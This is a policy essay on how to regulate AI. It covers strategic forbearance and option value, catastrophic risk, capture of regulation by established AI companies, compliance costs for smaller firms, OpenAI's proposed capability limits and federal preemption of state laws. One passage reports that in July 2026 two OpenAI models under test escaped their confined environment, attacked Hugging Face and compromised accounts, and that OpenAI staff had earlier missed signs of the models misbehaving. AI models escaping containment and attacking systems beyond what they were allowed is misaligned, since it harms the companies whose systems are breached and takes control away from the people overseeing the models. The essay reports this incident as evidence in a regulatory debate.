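Lawmakers may do better to delay a costly, hard-to-reverse decision if they expect to learn more. Economists call the gain from waiting option value. ICLE applied this idea to AI in its October 2025 comments to the White House science office. Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout wrote the comments, according to a press release from ICLE (2025). Hurwitz did not sign them, though they quote his work with Manne.

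Fruits, Sperry and Stout call their policy "strategic forbearance". Agencies would enforce existing law and watch how companies use AI, then write narrower rules for the problems that appear. The comments contain no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the argument. Suppose a rule costs 100 and prevents all harm from the day it takes effect. The technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. If lawmakers wait, they will find out whether it is, but if so, some of the harm will occur before they can respond.

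| Policy | Total harm 250, of which 40 comes early | Total harm 500, of which 400 comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | 100 |
| Never act | 30% × 250 = 75 | 30% × 500 = 150 |
| Wait, and act if the technology is harmful | 30% × (40 + 100) = 42 | 30% × (400 + 100) = 150 |

When only 40 of the harm comes early, waiting is clearly best, because lawmakers have a 70% chance of never needing the rule and can still prevent most of the damage if they do need it. When 400 comes early, waiting is no better than doing nothing, because only 100 of harm is left to prevent by the time lawmakers respond, and preventing it costs 100. In that case, acting now costs less on average, even though the technology will probably turn out to be harmless.

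The break-even point is an early harm of about 233. It rises to 900 if the chance of harm is 10% and falls to 100 if the chance is 50%. People who disagree about precaution may therefore agree on the logic but differ about how likely the harm is or how quickly it would arrive.

Waiting also has little value if nobody learns anything. In the case where waiting works best, the expected cost is 75 if lawmakers never find out whether the technology is harmful, compared with 42 if they do. The information is therefore worth up to 33 to them, which is an argument for reporting rules under ICLE's own framework. Yet ICLE asserts in its comments, without citing evidence, that disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". Elsewhere it recommends mandatory monitoring for AI medical devices that regulators approve provisionally.

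The case for precaution also depends on which decision is harder to reverse. The comments cite a 1974 article on environmental preservation by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In their setting, nobody could restore a natural area once it was developed, so option value favoured protecting it. Fruits, Sperry and Stout apply the same reasoning to AI regulation, which they fear will be hard to undo. They have some grounds for this, because outdated rules often survive for years. But releasing a dangerous model for download is harder to reverse than passing a statute that a legislature can later repeal, because nobody can recall the copies once people around the world have them.

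Their precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004, Congress barred most federal safety rules for the design of passenger spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches and investigate accidents, and operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing. ICLE credits the policy with helping a large industry grow. The policy is a reasonable example of learning before regulating, but it included licences from the start, and its passengers had agreed to the danger, unlike people whose accounts an AI agent breaks into. Congress also set the ban to end in 2012 but kept extending it, so a temporary wait can become a long one.

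Winter and Bullock's version of the argument takes these delays more seriously. They too would avoid heavy regulation for now, but they point out that a government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and design flexible powers. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may be too late. In the example, slow preparation turns preventable later harm into early harm that a rule can't prevent. They would spend almost without limit on preparation, which is a much more active policy than leaving AI to existing law.

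### Rare and catastrophic harm

The case for precaution is strongest when the harm would be enormous and sudden. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, calls such events "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI developers face strong pressure to outpace competitors and do not bear the full cost of harms to society at large, a wider form of the judgment-proof problem. New abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow, so one model's safety record may be a poor guide to the next model's safety.

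Kolt proposes giving more weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a rule costs 100 and would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 50,000. The expected loss is 50, so the rule fails an ordinary analysis. If the analyst triples the weight of the loss because society could not recover from it, the figure becomes 150 and the rule passes.

The multiplier is hard to choose because advocates can justify almost any rule by imagining a bad enough disaster. If the loss is infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions in democracies might only leave the research to authoritarian states. These are fair objections to a ban, but they have less force against measures that cost little. Kolt's other principles include experimenting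 with different kinds of regulation and evaluating the results, which is close to what Hurwitz and Manne recommend.

The denominator test also works least well for catastrophes, because the numerator stays at zero until the first one happens. A thousand trials without a disaster rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about three in 1,000. That might be good enough for a minor fault, but not for a disaster that kills thousands of people. The calculation also assumes that the next model will behave like the last.

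The intrusion at Hugging Face is limited evidence for this argument. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment and attacked the company, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not anticipated this, according to New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the models compromised part of Hugging Face's systems and that, according to OpenAI, four accounts at four other companies were also compromised. OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice earlier misbehaviour by its models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

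The breach was not a catastrophe, and Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about it steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that he also wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his company would not take legal action for the time being. If victims don't sue, courts have no chance to decide how existing law applies.

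The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its models in a way it did not foresee, though not how likely a disaster is. Because it happened during testing, anyone monitoring only products already in use would have missed the warning. In August, OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on it, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

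Hurwitz has said little about catastrophic risk, and both of his long discussions of AI predate this incident. In 2023, after a joking greeting to "future AI overlords", he called himself a supporter of AI and said that people need not fear it. In 2025 he mentioned P(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, only to say that academics' pessimism need not take that form. Chilson criticized "doomers" more sharply on that panel.

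He came closest to discussing human extinction in another reference to *Dune*. In the later novels, people avoid extinction by scattering so widely that no single empire can govern them. Hurwitz said he would rather live in an ungovernable world with many competing ideas, though he accepted that bad things would happen there and that society also needs a strong government with limits on its power. Dispersal is a reasonable protection against a bad ruler, but it would be less effective against harmful software, which can spread wherever there is a network.

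In the two discussions, Hurwitz did not estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe or say what evidence would persuade him to support precaution. He also did not say how his denominator test should apply to a harm that society could suffer only once.

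## Regulation and the position of established AI companies

Hurwitz's third premise is that a rule can prevent real harm and still protect the companies already in the market. His main example is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in May 2023 asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. On the 2025 panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Hurwitz applied public choice theory to the request by asking what OpenAI stood to gain from it.

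Hurwitz thought established AI companies stood to gain a good deal from calling for regulation. Warning that a product could destroy the world also advertises how powerful it is. New rules would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. And an executive who asks for regulation is likely to be involved when officials write it, and can help to prevent worse-informed rules later, perhaps including rules from other countries.

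This explains why a company might ask for regulation, but it doesn't show why Altman did. At the hearing he proposed licences for the most capable models, as Hurwitz's account would predict, but he also said he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers, which fits that account less well. His motive matters less than how the rule is designed, because a sincere request can still lead to a law that shuts out competitors.

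Hurwitz conceded that cooperation between companies and government can do a lot of good. He cited AT&T, whose engineers at Bell Labs worked with officials on technologies that served public, military and commercial purposes. He called such arrangements self-serving but "not entirely bad".

The history of Bell Labs supports both parts of that judgment. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and for years federal regulators let it stop customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network. In 1956 it settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but found no effect within the industry, where AT&T could still exclude competitors. The partnership helped produce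 the transistor, but other industries gained more from Bell Labs' work once the government made AT&T share its patents.

In July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, seven AI companies including OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Hurwitz called them "a bag of promises". Baker (2023) reported in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that he and Hurwitz found some of them empty and others substantial, but didn't say which. A promise to let outside experts test models before release has some substance, because people can check whether it happened. A promise to prioritise research on AI's risks to society is emptier, since almost any amount of research would satisfy it.

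Companies did not always keep even the more specific promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used public conduct to score the 16 companies that had signed by then. The average score was about half the available points. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they kept secret, which the scoring would miss.

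The commitments gave the companies publicity and influence, as Hurwitz's account predicts. They did not make entry harder, because they bound only the companies that signed.

### Compliance costs and smaller companies

Rules keep competitors out mainly when they impose fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. Suppose lawyers, audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. The small company can't raise its prices by a fifth when its rival hardly needs to raise its own. If the rule keeps out even one serious competitor, the large company may gain more than the $2 million it pays. Costs that rise with sales, such as a fee for each user, give the large company no such advantage.

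In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that a company as large as his has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one just getting started might struggle. Nick Gillespie quotes the remark in Reason.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout make the same argument about AI in ICLE's comments to the White House. They write that the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative", but the figure they give is a 2022 forecast about state privacy laws, not AI regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that a patchwork of such laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The forecast doesn't show whether small companies would lose customers to large ones.

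The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

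Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that half as many new ones arrived. Some of the lost apps may have handled personal data badly, so losing them may have had some benefit.

Both studies are good evidence that a broad rule can hurt small companies. They are weaker evidence about the effects of laws aimed at a few large AI developers, because the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size. American laws of that kind are too new for a comparable study. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027.

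### What a revenue threshold leaves out

The RAISE Act applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The $2 million cost in the example would be less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue, and the company with $10 million would pay nothing. The threshold therefore removes most of the direct cost that worries Hurwitz. Fruits, Sperry and Stout objected to an earlier version of the bill because developers of open-source models could not avoid New York's law if other people might deploy their models there. The threshold partly answers this objection, since small developers no longer need to avoid the law.

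Some indirect burdens remain. Start-ups that build products on a large developer's model may pay part of its compliance costs through higher prices. Business customers and insurers may start to expect the same paperwork from every supplier, even where the law doesn't require it. A company approaching $500 million has a slight reason to grow more slowly. A later legislature could also lower the threshold.

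A more serious problem is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has sold much. Such a company may also be judgment-proof, so the revenue threshold may exempt the developers whom lawsuits deter least. Lawmakers could instead rely only on the computing power used to train a model. That would cover these start-ups but bring back some of the burden on newcomers.

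A licence would raise the stakes. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published proposals for outside scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable ones, before release:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first.
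- Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Most start-ups would fall outside all three systems because they don't build frontier models. Start-ups that wanted to build them would need certification, and the leading companies already have the lawyers and security staff for that process. Hurwitz's concern about who has a say in regulation applies most directly to Hassabis's plan, since the companies would pay for the body that reviews them. Amodei's agency might be more independent, but its power to block a release would also make it more valuable to capture.

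### Lobbying for weaker rules

Public choice theory also predicts capture that leaves too little regulation. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $100 million and save each of 300 million people $3. The rule is worth having because it saves $900 million and costs $500 million. But each company has a strong reason to fight it, while hardly anyone would lobby for it to save $3. Hurwitz warned Hendrix in 2023 that parts of society would try to capture a strong government for their own gain. A company that persuades officials not to regulate it has captured the government just as much as one that persuades them to burden its rivals.

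OpenAI has also lobbied in this direction. In 2022 it urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, as *Time* magazine later reported. In May 2025, two years after he proposed licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and others backed Leading the Future, a political group that started that year with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

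These efforts fit the idea that the leading companies support rules they help to design and resist those they don't. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies want regulation in general because it protects them. Hurwitz's premise is therefore a good reason to examine who wrote a bill and who would pay for it, but it doesn't show that having no bill is neutral.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI

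On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman also asked, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

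OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

A company with one of the most capable models might support a limit out of self-interest, because it would stop others from overtaking it. Critics had made a similar charge in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing development, as Fortune (2026) reported. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies could just stop. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls the suspicion that such companies want to keep competitors out "a charge, not a proven motive".

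Sinofsky's reply overlooks that a company that stops alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. A sincere company would therefore ask for a common limit. Axios also reports that Altman called the intrusion at Hugging Face the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

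OpenAI has given up some competitive advantage for its position. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It also published its perplexity scores, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing the scores despite the real disadvantage to itself.

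A limit on capability also differs from a fixed compliance cost because it stops the leader first. A rival six months behind could keep improving until it reached the same limit, so OpenAI could lose its technical lead. But OpenAI would keep its customers, and companies would then compete more on price and distribution, where size helps. Nobody can yet tell which effect would be larger, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

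OpenAI's rivals could also object to using perplexity as the measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that perplexity ignores what models learn after their initial training on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity alone would favour companies that are good at reinforcement learning and push all companies to rely on it more.

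Hurwitz's own field, antitrust, offers a further reason for caution. Like the AI companies, members of a cartel each gain by breaking their agreement, so they too would welcome an outside enforcer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A safety motive may not be a valid defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected the public. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the common limits individually, might carry less legal risk but would be easier to abandon.

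### State experiments and federal preemption

Conflicting state laws can add to compliance costs. In 2023 Hurwitz told Hendrix that it is hard to run an internet on which one state demands age verification and another effectively outlaws biometrics. He called the uncertainty "no way to run an economy", though he was talking about technology laws in general and expected the chaos to pass. He thought Congress might respond if states did serious damage, since federal law can preempt, or displace, state law.

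Yet he valued the "laboratory of the states", in which one state tries a policy and the others learn from the result, and he regretted that a national economy leaves less room for such experiments. He suggested, for example, that if some states cut back their large public school systems, researchers could see whether social media did children less harm there. He had also found that people in Nebraska understood rural broadband much better than most of the people he talked to in Washington.

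Fruits, Sperry and Stout are less willing to leave AI regulation to the states. They ask Congress to preempt state laws on how companies design, develop, train and validate AI models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. They argue persuasively that a company can't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule on training becomes a rule for the whole country. Such a rule is also a poor experiment, because every state is affected, leaving none for comparison. The argument is much weaker for laws on how people use AI, such as in schools or election campaigns, because those laws can differ from state to state.

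They also claim that costs grow "multiplicatively" with the number of jurisdictions, but this depends on whether the laws conflict. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Their example of hiring software is more convincing. A supplier with clients in Colorado, California and New York City has to follow three sets of definitions, audit procedures and disclosure duties.

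Their model for preemption is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court has read those words broadly enough to stop states from using consumer-protection law against misleading fare advertisements. Similar wording about the "design" of AI could undo the balance they want by blocking suits from people injured by badly designed systems. Since Hurwitz's first premise relies on such suits, Congress would need to exempt them clearly.

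Two later articles on ICLE's website take the same position as the comments. ICLE's *A Sensible Federal Framework for AI (If Congress Can Stick to It)* welcomes the Trump administration's 2026 proposals and warns of "fragmented state-level experimentation". Hurwitz views state experiments more favourably. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) also prefers a federal baseline to fifty competing regimes, though he thinks the administration's plan leaves important gaps.

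A historical study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption. The industry also has to form a national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Training AI models probably meets that test, but many uses of AI may not. The study also found that Congress is most likely to regulate when companies fear a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one, which suggests that state laws help bring about the federal law that replaces them.

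The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal bill, seems to fit this pattern. LawAI reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who had strongly supported more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption as a compromise. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues against preemption, saying that its supporters exaggerate the costs of regulation and play down the costs of having none. That criticism is strongest if Congress displaces state rules without writing adequate federal ones, which would suit companies trying to avoid regulation altogether.
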